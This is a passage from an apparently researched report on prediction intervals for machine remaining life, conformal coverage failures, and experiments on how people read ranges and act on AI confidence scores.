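Robinson held out 30 percent of the training engines and compared standard conformalized quantile regression with the version that has unequal error shares. Both targeted 90 percent coverage. The value of r was 2 on FD001 and FD003 and 3 on FD002 and FD004. In the table, an early miss is an engine that failed before the lower end of its interval.

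| Dataset | Operating conditions | Fault types | Test engines | Coverage with unequal shares | Early misses, standard | Early misses, unequal shares | Increase in average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 92% | 5 | 3 | 2% |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 259 | 91% | 16 | 9 | 7% |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 88% | 8 | 5 | 10% |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 248 | 92% | 16 | 5 | 4% |

Across the 707 test engines, early misses fell from 45 to 22, close to the limit of about 19 set by the chosen shares. Late misses rose from 22 to 40. Total coverage barely changed, so someone who saw only total coverage would think the two methods equally safe. For a planner worried about engines failing in service, halving the early misses is probably worth intervals that are 2 to 10 percent wider.

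Intervals from a bell curve have also come close to their target coverage. Sharma's 95 percent intervals had coverage between 93.5 and 95.2 percent on the four datasets. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* used records from airliners in commercial service. A Gaussian process trained on two compressors gave 95 percent intervals with coverage of 93.2, 97.1 and 94.8 percent on three others.

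The compressor results are encouraging because the data are real, but they are weaker than they look. Each percentage comes from many overlapping moments in the life of a single compressor, so the test has at most three independent cases. The model predicted the share of life remaining, which the researchers converted into flight hours by multiplying it by the compressor's total life. They knew the total life only because the compressor had already reached the end of its service. A planner would have to estimate the total life, and the study's own estimate was 21 percent too high for one of the three compressors.

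Coverage can fall sharply when a new kind of fault appears. In *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou trained two models, a neural network and one that represented wear as a series of hidden stages, on 64 engines with compressor faults. On 16 similar engines, the models' 95 percent intervals had coverage of 98 and 97 percent. On a dataset that also included fan faults, coverage fell to 72 percent for the neural network and 82 percent for the other model. The typical error rose from about 34 cycles to 82, and the intervals didn't widen enough to match. Neither model's intervals were conformal, but conformal calibration on the original engines would have been vulnerable to the same problem, because none of the held-out errors would have come from engines with fan faults.

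### Good averages and bad subgroups

Coverage can also fail within a group even when nothing about the data has changed. Boruah repeated a test on 50 random splits of 437 steel samples. Split conformal prediction had an overall coverage of 91.8 percent, slightly above the 90 percent target. The table divides the samples into quarters by predicted strength and compares split conformal prediction with two other methods.

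| Predicted strength | Split conformal | Gaussian process | Separate calibration for each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.9% | 97.4% | 92.8% |
| Second quarter | 97.4% | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| Third quarter | 96.6% | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Highest quarter | 75.8% | 73.9% | 93.5% |

The model's errors were about 2.7 times as spread out for the strongest steels as for the rest, but split conformal prediction gave every sample the same width. The intervals were too wide for three quarters of the samples and too narrow for the strongest steels, where, according to Boruah, engineers work with the smallest safety margins. The Gaussian process could vary the width of its intervals but gave the strongest steels the narrowest intervals of the five methods compared, so an engineer who took a narrow interval as a sign of reliability would have trusted it most for the steels where it was least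 accurate.

Calibrating each quarter separately solved the problem but made intervals 9 percent wider on average than split conformal prediction did. Part of the improvement came from the small size of the groups, about 22 calibration samples each, because rounding up makes the method more cautious when there are few samples. Scaling by predicted error size raised coverage in the highest quarter to 87.2 percent without increasing the average width. Conformalized quantile regression added the same correction everywhere, so it reached only 81.6 percent in that quarter, even though its intervals were about twice as wide on average.

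Boruah found no tendency to predict too high or too low for the strongest steels, so these results show low coverage for one group rather than misses concentrated on one side. Robinson's engines show both problems, with an imbalance between early and late misses and coverage of only 77 percent for FD002 engines with 20 to 40 cycles left. However, a planner couldn't look up that figure for a particular engine without knowing its true remaining life. Users can apply coverage figures grouped by predicted value, as Boruah's are, because they have the prediction.

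Developers can calibrate intervals only for the groups they think of. Boruah cites a 2021 proof by Barber and colleagues that no method can guarantee the stated coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the distribution.

### What an average guarantee means for one machine

A mechanic can reasonably treat a 90 percent interval as having a 90 percent chance of being right if he or she knows of nothing that distinguishes this engine from those in the test. If the engine has just moved to a desert route or developed an unfamiliar vibration, the mechanic has good reason to trust the interval less, but cannot use the guarantee to calculate how much less.

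Choosing which engines to look at can have a similar effect. Suppose an airline has 90 percent intervals for 1,000 engines, and 100 of the intervals are wrong. The workshop examines only the 100 engines with the shortest predicted lives. If 40 of the wrong intervals belong to those engines, coverage is 60 percent among them and 93 percent among the other 900.

Wrong intervals can also persist even if the software updates them daily. Average coverage would be 90 percent if ten engines in a hundred had wrong intervals every day and the rest never did, though users might expect each engine's interval to be wrong about one day in ten. An engine with a hidden defect could easily be one of the ten, so a series of similar intervals for the same engine is not independent confirmation.

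### Good coverage with the wrong curve

The results from Sharma and the compressor study are consistent with the theory that RUL rarely follows a bell curve. Intervals calculated from the wrong distribution can still contain the true value as often as intended, as the example of drifting wear showed. Neither study reports how many true values fell below its intervals and how many fell above.

The cap makes the comparison on simulated engines even less informative because it removes every value above 125 cycles, and skewed lifetimes often differ from a bell curve in their long right tail.

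Sharma's other figures suggest that the bell curve fit imperfectly. Across the 90, 95 and 99 percent levels, coverage was off by up to 7 percentage points. The 95 percent intervals were off by at most 1.5 points, so the larger errors must have occurred at the other two levels. On FD001, the model also overestimated one engine's remaining life by 50 cycles, which is an error in the dangerous direction. One engine proves little, but even if its standard deviation had been twice the average of 8.4 cycles, a bell curve would give such an early failure a chance of only about 1 in 700, and the test had 100 engines.

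The risk of rare early failures is the hardest to check. If an airline wants the risk of failure before service to be 1 in 1,000, we would expect less than one such failure among all 707 C-MAPSS test engines. The conformal method needs at least 999 held-out errors to provide a useful lower bound at that level. A developer can calculate the same risk from a Gaussian with any mean and standard deviation, however few failures they have seen. For a familiar type of engine, the tests support using a Gaussian 95 percent interval as a rough range, but they give little reason to believe a 1-in-1,000 risk calculated from the same curve.

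## Experiments on how people read ranges

Even if an interval contains the true value as often as it should, it doesn't show which values inside it are likely. A mechanic who reads "21 to 99 cycles" has to guess, and experiments with weather, climate and health forecasts show that people guess in different ways.

### What people assume about the values inside

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies on how people think values are distributed within a numerical range. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants saw a range and chose one of three descriptions: all values are equally likely, values in the middle are more likely, or values at the extremes are more likely. When the range came with no other information, people split about evenly between "equally likely"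 and "middle more likely", and a small percentage chose the extremes.

Part of the variation came from differences in numeracy (skill with numbers), as more numerate people more often thought that the middle values were the most likely. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level, as in "60 cycles, 95 percent interval 21 to 99", made people less likely to choose either of the other descriptions. Simple graphs also made people's answers more similar. Participants treated a range of probabilities much like a range of outcomes, so the same differences probably affect how people read a display such as "15 percent (10 to 16)".

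Some people disregard the best estimate when they are also given a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes early research by Johnson and Slovic on the cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water. Participants read that the most likely risk was 1 in a million, but it could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was the correct one, though they may have been expressing caution or distrust rather than a belief about the distribution. For remaining life, the low end of the range is the worrying one, so a mechanic with the same attitude might treat "21 to 99" as a forecast of 21.

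Tak, Toet and Van Erp (2015), in *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, showed participants graphs with an uncertainty range and asked them to estimate the chance that the temperature would exceed a given value. According to the review *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), their answers closely resembled a bell curve, although participants with low numeracy assumed a flatter shape. The type of graph had the most effect on estimates for temperatures outside the range. Participants also judged equivalent positions in wide and narrow ranges differently, although under a bell curve a value halfway between the center and the edge, for example, has the same chance of being exceeded in both.

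### Why a 95 percent range can seem flat

The percentage attached to a range can also change the shape of the distribution people infer. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 200 psychology students the average yearly rainfall of four invented towns. The students read that a year's total had a 95 percent chance of being within 12 inches of the average in one town, 90 percent within 10 inches in another, 75 percent within 7 inches in a third and 60 percent within 5 inches in the fourth. All four statements fit nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches.

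The students then judged how likely next year's total was to be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38, 68 and 86 percent for every town. Rinne and Mazzocco asked for quick, intuitive estimates to discourage calculation. They then worked out which shape best fitted each student's three answers. The table shows the results for the 194 students who gave complete and coherent answers.

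| Range shown | Bell curve | Sharper peak than a bell curve | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent, ±5 inches | 79 | 83 | 32 |
| 75 percent, ±7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90 percent, ±10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95 percent, ±12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 |

With the 95 percent range, nearly half the students gave answers that best fitted a flat distribution, about three times as many as with the 60 percent range. They also tended to overestimate the uncertainty. A student of average numeracy put the chance of a total within 6 inches at 58 percent, 10 points too low. Even students whose answers fitted a bell curve made it too wide, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 inches.

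A simple calculation probably explains many of the flat answers. Because 6 inches is half of 12, a student in a hurry might halve 95 percent and answer 48. The same rule gives 24 percent for 3 inches and 71 percent for 9. The "flat" group averaged about 23, 48 and 76 percent for 3, 6 and 9 inches. The rule fails because the outer parts of a bell curve hold little probability. Reducing the range from 12 inches to 10 on each side removes a sixth of its width but only 5 percentage points of probability.

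Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that people have poor intuitions about extreme outcomes and use proportional arithmetic instead. This would explain why 52 percent of students with the highest scores on a short math test gave flat answers for the 95 percent range, compared with 35 percent of the lowest scorers. The high scorers still made smaller errors overall, and with the 75 percent range they were the most likely to give answers that fitted a bell curve. Having taken a statistics course made no difference.

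In Dieckmann and colleagues' studies, by contrast, numerate people were more likely to judge the middle values more probable. Different tasks may explain this, since someone can know that the middle is more likely and still halve 95 percent when asked for a number.

The classification of any one student is unreliable, because it rests on only three answers and one shape often fitted only slightly better than another. The shift toward flat answers is more convincing, because every student saw all four percentages and Rinne and Mazzocco varied the order.

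They concluded that a 75 percent interval may often be a better convention than a 95 percent one. For the March engine, the 75 percent interval would be 37 to 83 cycles. This might give a planner a better sense of the likely values, but one engine in eight would fail before the lower end, and the display would no longer show the rarer failures that can ground an aircraft.

### When the reader assumes the wrong shape

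Rinne and Mazzocco chose rainfall partly because a bell curve is a natural assumption for it. Remaining life often has a differently shaped distribution, so even a reader who assumes a bell curve, as is natural for rainfall, can be badly wrong. The table applies the two most common readings to three correct 95 percent intervals from earlier examples. Its values are calculated, and none of the experiments described here tested how people read such intervals for machines.

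| Interval shown | Event | If the reader assumes a flat distribution | If the reader assumes a bell curve | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March engine, 21 to 99 cycles | Failure within 30 cycles | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Drifting wear, 18 to 113 cycles | Failure before the middle of the range | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Two kinds of pump, 12 to 99 cycles | Failure between cycles 30 and 50 | 22% | 28% | 0.1% |

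Both readers would expect half of the parts with drifting wear to last beyond about 65 cycles, but only a fifth do. Rinne and Mazzocco thought it wouldn't be sensible to present a range for distributions with two peaks, such as the pumps'.

The assumed shape matters less near the ends of the range. A correct 95 percent interval puts 2.5 percent of the probability below its lower end, so a reader who knows this can't be far wrong about the risk just above that point. The pumps' true chance of failing within 20 cycles is 8 percent. A reader who assumes a flat shape would estimate 11 percent, and one who assumes a bell curve would estimate 5 percent. A planner who only worries about early failure may therefore do reasonably well with the wrong shape, but one who uses the middle of the range to schedule spare parts and workshop time would not.

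### Better decisions than with a single number

People can misjudge the shape and still benefit from a range. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) ran three experiments with forecasts of the daytime high and nighttime low temperature. Some participants saw only a single number for each, while others also saw a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the actual temperature. Participants estimated temperatures and decided on precautions, such as whether to issue a freeze warning.

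Participants who were given ranges made better decisions and were more decisive. They could see whether the temperature that mattered for the decision, such as the freezing point, was inside the range. They were also better at identifying unreliable forecasts.

Savelli and Joslyn also asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that wouldn't surprise them. People who had seen only a single number gave a wider span than people who had seen a range. The single-number group already knew that forecasts can be wrong, but they expected larger errors than the range group did.

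People can use a range without being able to explain it. In earlier research from the same laboratory, most participants couldn't accurately explain such an interval in their own words. Using a range doesn't seem to require much education either. The 2021 review *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites an experiment by Grounds and colleagues (2017) in which people again used a range successfully in their decisions. Numerical uncertainty helped people with a high school education or less as much as it helped people who had gone to college. But participants also tended to assume a fairly flat distribution within the range.

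### Mistaking a range for a certain fact

Savelli and Joslyn discovered a more basic misunderstanding by accident. In one format, a bracket marked the 80 percent range, with the single best forecast in the middle. For example, the best forecast for the daytime high might be 41°F, with a bracket from 36 to 46. When asked for the most likely daytime high, some participants gave the top of the bracket, 46 in this example, and for the nighttime low they gave the bottom of its bracket. In all, 36 percent mistook the ends of a bracket for the day's high and low, even though a prominent key defined each number.

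Savelli and Joslyn call this the deterministic construal error. These participants thought the graphic was a definite forecast of how the temperature would change between day and night, and did not notice that it showed uncertainty at all.

The researchers tried several ways to prevent the error:

- They drew the bracket with broken lines, and in another version replaced it with a bar that had blurred, transparent ends.
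- They turned the bracket around so that people would probably read the best forecast first.
- They put the key inside the forecast.
- They added a line connecting the daytime high to the nighttime low, to show where the real daily change was.
- They replaced the range with the best forecast and a plus-or-minus number.

People still made the error in every version of the graphic. When the range appeared only in words and numbers, 94 percent correctly identified the daytime high and nighttime low.

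The 2021 review attributes the error at least partly to the graphic, which may make a forecast seem more concrete and therefore more certain. The graphic can't explain all of the error, because the plus-or-minus version was hardly a graphic and still misled people. The wording of the text version may have helped as much as the absence of a picture.

The error's effect on decisions is less clear. According to the review, participants who misread the bracket made worse decisions about warnings, yet the bracket and the text led to equally good decisions overall. These findings can both be true if the misreading affected too few decisions to noticeably change the group's average. Savelli and Joslyn found no advantage of the graphics over text that would make up for the misunderstanding.

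Habit probably contributes too. Weather websites often show a high and a low for each day, so participants expected to see them and interpreted the range that way. The review also suggests that one definite outcome is easier to think about than many possible ones, and that people settle on the easier interpretation before they realize there is another.

Even experts can mistake a probability for an amount. A third of professional weather forecasters thought that stronger color on a map meant more rain, when it meant a higher probability of rain. People can make similar mistakes when they read only text. In a German survey, most people took a 30 percent chance of rain to mean that it would rain in 30 percent of the area or for 30 percent of the time.

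Many experiments can't detect the deterministic construal error because the researchers tell participants beforehand that a graphic shows uncertainty. The review recommends starting with an open question about what the graphic means and showing each person only one format, since a question about probability can reveal the right interpretation to participants.

A mechanic could make a similar mistake with "21 to 99 cycles" by reading it as a specification, with a guaranteed minimum life and an absolute maximum. The mechanic could also read it as a recommended period for servicing the engine, especially if the software calls it an "interval", a word that maintenance staff already use for the time between services. These are guesses, but they would be easy to test. The closest equivalent of Savelli and Joslyn's text version would be a sentence such as "This engine has a 95 percent chance of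 failing between 21 and 99 cycles from now."

### Mistaking the average for the next case

A reader who recognizes that a range expresses uncertainty can still misunderstand what the uncertainty is about. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology whether six statements about a confidence interval were true. All six were false, but the researchers accepted more than three on average (Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers, 2018), which is slightly worse than random guessing. First-year students with no training in statistical inference did about as well as the researchers.

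Miller and Ulrich objected in 2015 that respondents may have understood some statements in an unusual but correct sense. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues defended their original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015). The dispute matters little to most end users, but they need to know whether a range is for an average or for the next case.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports two experiments that tested this difference. Participants saw the effect of a treatment with either a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean or a 95 percent prediction interval for individual outcomes. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect, were willing to pay more for the treatment, and underestimated how much individual outcomes varied. Changing the scale of the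 axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animations that showed one possible outcome after another reduced it more.

Showing the wrong kind of interval can mislead readers more than showing none. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, found that people often overestimated a treatment's effectiveness when they saw only the difference between two averages, and that adding confidence intervals could make them overestimate it more.

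For machines, the confusion could hide a serious risk. Suppose 100 engines with the same readings as the March engine lasted 60 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The 95 percent confidence interval for their average life is about 56 to 64 cycles. A mechanic who took this for a forecast would think failure within 30 cycles was practically impossible, when the true chance is about 7 percent. Hofman and colleagues' results suggest that such misreadings are likely if software displays an interval for the average, though they studied treatments, not equipment. A developer who can calculate a prediction interval can avoid the problem by showing that instead and labeling it as a range for this engine.

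### Does a wide range mean more certainty or less?

A wider range is more likely to contain the outcome, but it can also make the forecaster seem less knowledgeable. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues examined this conflict in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, which reports five experiments with 923 people, including students in Britain and Norway and online workers in the United States. Participants read forecasts from two fictional teams of scientists. In one example, the first team predicted a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C, and the second predicted a rise of 2.2 to 5.4°C.

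The first range contains the second, so it is at least as likely to be right. Yet most participants thought the narrower range conveyed more certainty. Even when asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40 percent chose the wider one. A mechanic comparing two programs might similarly prefer the one with narrower intervals, even if they are narrow only because the developer left out part of the uncertainty.

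Stating the probability of each range helps people judge which forecast is more certain. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) first gave 250 Americans two geologists' forecasts of how far lava would flow, without percentages. 88 percent thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain. In a second experiment, 248 people read flood forecasts of "4–7 km" with 50 percent probability and "2–9 km" with 90 percent probability, and 87 percent thought the geologist with the wider range was more certain.

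The percentages had much less influence once people knew what had happened. Participants learned that the flood had extended 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside the narrow range but within the wide one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), the wide forecast averaged 6.1 and the narrow one 3.2. Yet the two forecasts were compatible, because a bell curve with half of its probability between 4 and 7 km has about 90 percent of it between 2 and 9. Teigen and colleagues call this the boundary effect. People treat the ends of a range as a line between right and wrong, even when the forecaster has said that half of all outcomes will be outside it.

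If maintenance staff judge forecasts in the same way, they will see an interval of 21 to 99 cycles as wrong if the engine fails at cycle 20 but right if it fails at cycle 22. The boundary effect is also a reason not to replace 95 percent intervals with 75 percent ones. The narrower intervals might give users a better idea of the distribution, but they would seem wrong about one time in four instead of one in 20.

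People's preferences can also influence how they read a range. The food safety authority's guidance describes later studies by Dieckmann's team, in which people's motivations and worldviews affected how likely they thought the different values in a range were. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability didn't explain this. A graph that made the correct interpretation clear weakened the effect, and in one case eliminated it. A manager who needs an aircraft to keep flying might likewise pay more attention to the 99 in "21 to 99" than to the 21. Showing the chance of failure before the next service would make such a reading harder.

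### From weather forecasts to machines

Errors that come from arithmetic or from the format probably carry over to maintenance, though the effects may differ in size. Someone who assigns half of the 95 percent probability to half of a rainfall range could easily do the same with a range of cycles. But the 36 percent who misread the temperature bracket had a familiar alternative in mind, the day's high and low, so that figure can't be used to estimate how many mechanics would misread an RUL interval.

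Prior knowledge also differs. People have years of experience with weather forecasts, and even when they see a single temperature, they correctly expect it to be less certain for more distant days. A mechanic may know engines well without knowing how far off a new program's predictions tend to be. The mechanic might expect the program's errors to be smaller than they are, whereas Savelli and Joslyn's participants expected forecast errors to be larger than they were. But a mechanic who uses the same program for months can learn from its errors, which the participants in a short experiment had little chance to do.

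The freeze warnings are the closest parallel to maintenance because both decisions depend on a threshold. If the next service is 30 cycles away, a mechanic can check whether 30 is inside the interval, much as participants checked the threshold temperature. This check is easy, but the developer's choice of percentage then determines how much risk the mechanic accepts. The March engine's 95 percent interval starts at 21 cycles, so 30 is inside it and the mechanic would service the engine early. Its 80 percent interval starts at 34, so the mechanic would wait, even though the chance of failure before the service is about 7 percent either way.

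## Experiments on how people use a stated class probability

A class probability such as "90 percent likely to fail within 30 cycles" refers to a single event, so a mechanic doesn't have to guess how values are spread inside a range, but still has to decide whether to believe the prediction and act on it. In most experiments on this decision, people see a case and a model's answer, with or without the model's confidence, and then give their own answer. Researchers measure agreement (how often the final answer matches the model's) and accuracy (how often it is correct). More agreement doesn't always mean more accuracy, because people who follow a model more often also follow more of its mistakes.

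### What makes people follow a model

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, asked 86 online workers to imagine a retirement village that uses AI to predict which residents are at risk of heart disease. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how likely they were to accept each prediction, then rated it again after seeing the model's confidence. Among people who saw only one wording, a confidence of 90 percent raised acceptance by 0.5 points on average, and 65 percent lowered it by about 0.25, even though 65 percent is well above chance for a yes-or-no question.

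One group read only that the AI was 90 percent confident, while another also read that it had been correct for 180 of 200 similar residents. Adding the counts made no significant difference to acceptance. A third group saw both versions. In 90 of 116 responses, they thought the version with counts would help them decide better, compared with 10 for the percentage alone. The version with counts also included the percentage, so people may have preferred it only because it gave them more information.

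The counts are useful because they show how much data supports the percentage. In the group that saw only the version with counts, acceptance rose when the record covered 200 residents and fell when it covered 20. But the 200-resident examples were a confident "at risk" prediction and an unconfident "not at risk" one, while the 20-resident examples were an unconfident "at risk" and a confident "not at risk". These combinations of prediction and confidence could also explain the result.

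Users often know a model's overall accuracy as well as its confidence in the current case. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) asked 1,224 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person judged 40 cases with a model's help. The model's confidence was always between 50 and 80 percent for some people and between 80 and 100 percent for others. The researchers told people that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60 or 90 percent and, after 20 cases, that it had been right in 55 or 95 percent of them.

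Higher stated confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be correct, by about 7 percentage points in the groups with the less accurate model, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed the predictions. The model's stated accuracy did affect how often they followed them, and after the first 20 cases, the model's record on those cases mattered most. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy, since a model that gets 11 of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent.

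Rechkemmer and Yin compared a model whose confidence was always fairly high with one whose confidence was always fairly low, so no participant saw a strong contrast between confident and unconfident predictions. Their results therefore don't show that people ignore differences in confidence from one case to the next. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that people trust a model more in cases where its confidence is higher. A 2025 experiment with a wider contrast between cases found that confidence also affects what people do.

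### Whether decisions improve

In that experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The model was correct in 32 of the 40 cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one with 100 people solving visual puzzles and one with 80 people answering logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. The models were right 60 percent of the time, and one group in each experiment saw a probability for every possible answer. The table shows average accuracy.

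| Task | People alone | With the model's answer | With its answer and probability | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Visual puzzles | 24.6% | at least 53.5% | 60.5% | 60% |
| Logic questions | not tested | 48.5% | 47.0% | 60% |

On the income task, people who saw the model's confidence did significantly better than people working alone, and slightly better than the model. People who saw only the model's answer, or its answer and its overall accuracy of 80 percent, did not do significantly better than people working alone.

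The researchers had chosen the cases so that the model had low confidence in four of its eight errors and high confidence in the other four. People who saw the model's confidence as well as its answers followed fewer of the low-confidence errors, but more of the high-confidence ones, than people who saw only the answers. Showing confidence is therefore likely to help less, or even do harm, if a model makes most of its errors with high confidence.

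Cohen and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding probabilities to the model's answers, but with only 20 people in each group, they could easily have missed a gain of a few points. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities corrected 35 percent of the model's errors and accepted 55 percent of its correct answers. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5 percent of the errors and accepted 62.5 percent of the correct answers. If these differences are real, the probabilities made people more skeptical of the model in general without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

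In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people make 40 predictions each about income, credit risk or students' grades. Seeing the model's answer produced most of the improvement over working alone. Seeing its uncertainty as well added a smaller gain that was barely significant (p = 0.049), and helped people judge which of their own answers were likely to be right. In a second experiment with 600 people, the display's format made no meaningful difference, whether it showed a single probability or a range, or used a needle or dots.

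Those conditions were unusually favorable because Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to check the uncertainty estimates before showing them to participants. They wrote that their method would be "reckless and naive" without that check, but a maintenance team doesn't know the correct answers in advance. Even with that check, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty estimates were more accurate than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its answers, and everyone else would have done at least as well by always copying the model.

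### Why a calibrated number can fail

A mechanic can learn from a calibrated percentage how often the model is right, but not how often the mechanic would be right in the same cases. Suppose a calibrated model makes 100 diagnoses, half with 95 percent confidence and half with 55 percent. A mechanic who always follows the model will get 75 right on average. Another mechanic follows the 50 confident diagnoses and makes the other 50 personally. If this mechanic is right in 70 percent of those 50, the average total rises to 82.5. If the faint signals that make the model's diagnoses uncertain also mislead the mechanic, who is right in only 40 percent, the average total falls to 67.5, even though the screen shows the same percentages.

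People are often poor judges of their own accuracy. In a preliminary study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing the model's answer. They were right 37 percent of the time but rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average. When the model's answer conflicted with theirs, each extra point of confidence reduced the odds that they would switch to it by about 42 percent. In *Why not both?* (2023), people's confidence in their own predictions had a slightly larger effect on their trust in the model than the model's confidence did.

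Marusich and colleagues suggest that so few people beat the model because both had exactly the same information. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also concluded that confidence scores alone don't improve joint decisions, and that it matters whether people have knowledge the model lacks that lets them correct its errors. This is a reason to expect better results in a workshop, where a mechanic can hear a noise or see a leak that the sensors miss.

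A model's overall accuracy can also distract users from its probability for the case at hand. If a calibrated model with 90 percent overall accuracy gives one diagnosis a 60 percent probability, the mechanic should rely on the 60 percent. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people doing a deception-detection task trusted a model more when told that its accuracy was only 50 percent than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the 50 percent as a frequency removed nearly all of the effect.

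Some people simply defer to the model. In the income experiment, adding confidence to the model's answers raised the odds of following them by about 35 percent overall. But people can also defer too little. Cohen and colleagues applied a rule to the responses of people who had seen probabilities for the visual puzzles. The rule used the model's answer if its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent, with nearly all of the gain coming from accepting correct model answers that people had rejected. The researchers applied the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well with new users, but the result shows that the probabilities contained useful information that people didn't use.

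According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used a version of the theory in which people treat a stated 90 percent as 79 percent and a stated 10 percent as 17 percent.

One study tested the effect of calibration on 150 people who decided whether to cancel outdoor plans because of a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. This had no significant effect on trust and hardly changed how closely people's choices followed the predictions. The original errors were fairly small and each person saw only 20 cases, so most people probably had little chance to notice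 the improvement.

Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated probabilities to offset the expected distortion, for example by displaying a calibrated 80 percent as about 90. In both tasks, people's choices followed the adjusted predictions significantly more closely than the unadjusted ones, although their reported trust didn't change. But the experiment measured how closely choices matched predictions, not whether the choices were better. The adjusted numbers are also no longer accurate probabilities, so a planner who used them to calculate expected costs would get the wrong result.

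### Numbers that are too high or too low

Larger errors in the displayed confidence affect decisions. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify which of three American cities a photograph showed. People working alone were right about 65 percent of the time. The model was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. In a second experiment, another 126 people first learned whether the model was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and received feedback during ten practice tasks. The gains below are increases in accuracy after people saw the model's advice.

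| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, no warning | Gain, no warning | Gain with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct on average) | 57% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The overconfident model was the most persuasive, but its users gained much less than users of the well-calibrated one because they accepted more wrong advice. Users of the underconfident model rejected too much good advice.

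Without the warning, only 29 percent of the people with the underconfident model and 26 percent of those with the overconfident one identified the problem, fewer than if they had guessed at random among the three options. Most thought the confidence was about right. With the warning and feedback, about three quarters identified the problem, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They lost trust in the model's answers as well as its confidence, although its answers were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident model accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often.

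Li and colleagues defined calibration only on average, not at each level of confidence. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm from stated confidence that is generally too high or too low than of the benefit of full calibration.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that exaggerating a model's confidence can make people's final decisions more accurate. Both findings could be right. Exaggeration can help when people reject too much good advice from a model that is much better than they are. In the photograph task the model was only about five points better than the participants, so they had less to gain from following it more often. Exaggeration is risky in maintenance because the model may be much better than the mechanic at one kind of fault and worse at another. Staff who discovered the exaggeration could also lose trust in the model's correct answers, as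 Li's participants did.

### Lists of possible classes

Prediction sets give users a list of possible classes instead of one class with a percentage. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment on three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Some participants had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely classes, and some saw a conformal prediction set, which is longer when the model is less sure. Participants also saw how often such lists contained the correct class. The lists didn't show probabilities or which class the model preferred.

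| Task | Three-class lists with the true class | Conformal lists with the true class | Average conformal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.7 classes |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.5 classes |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.8 classes |

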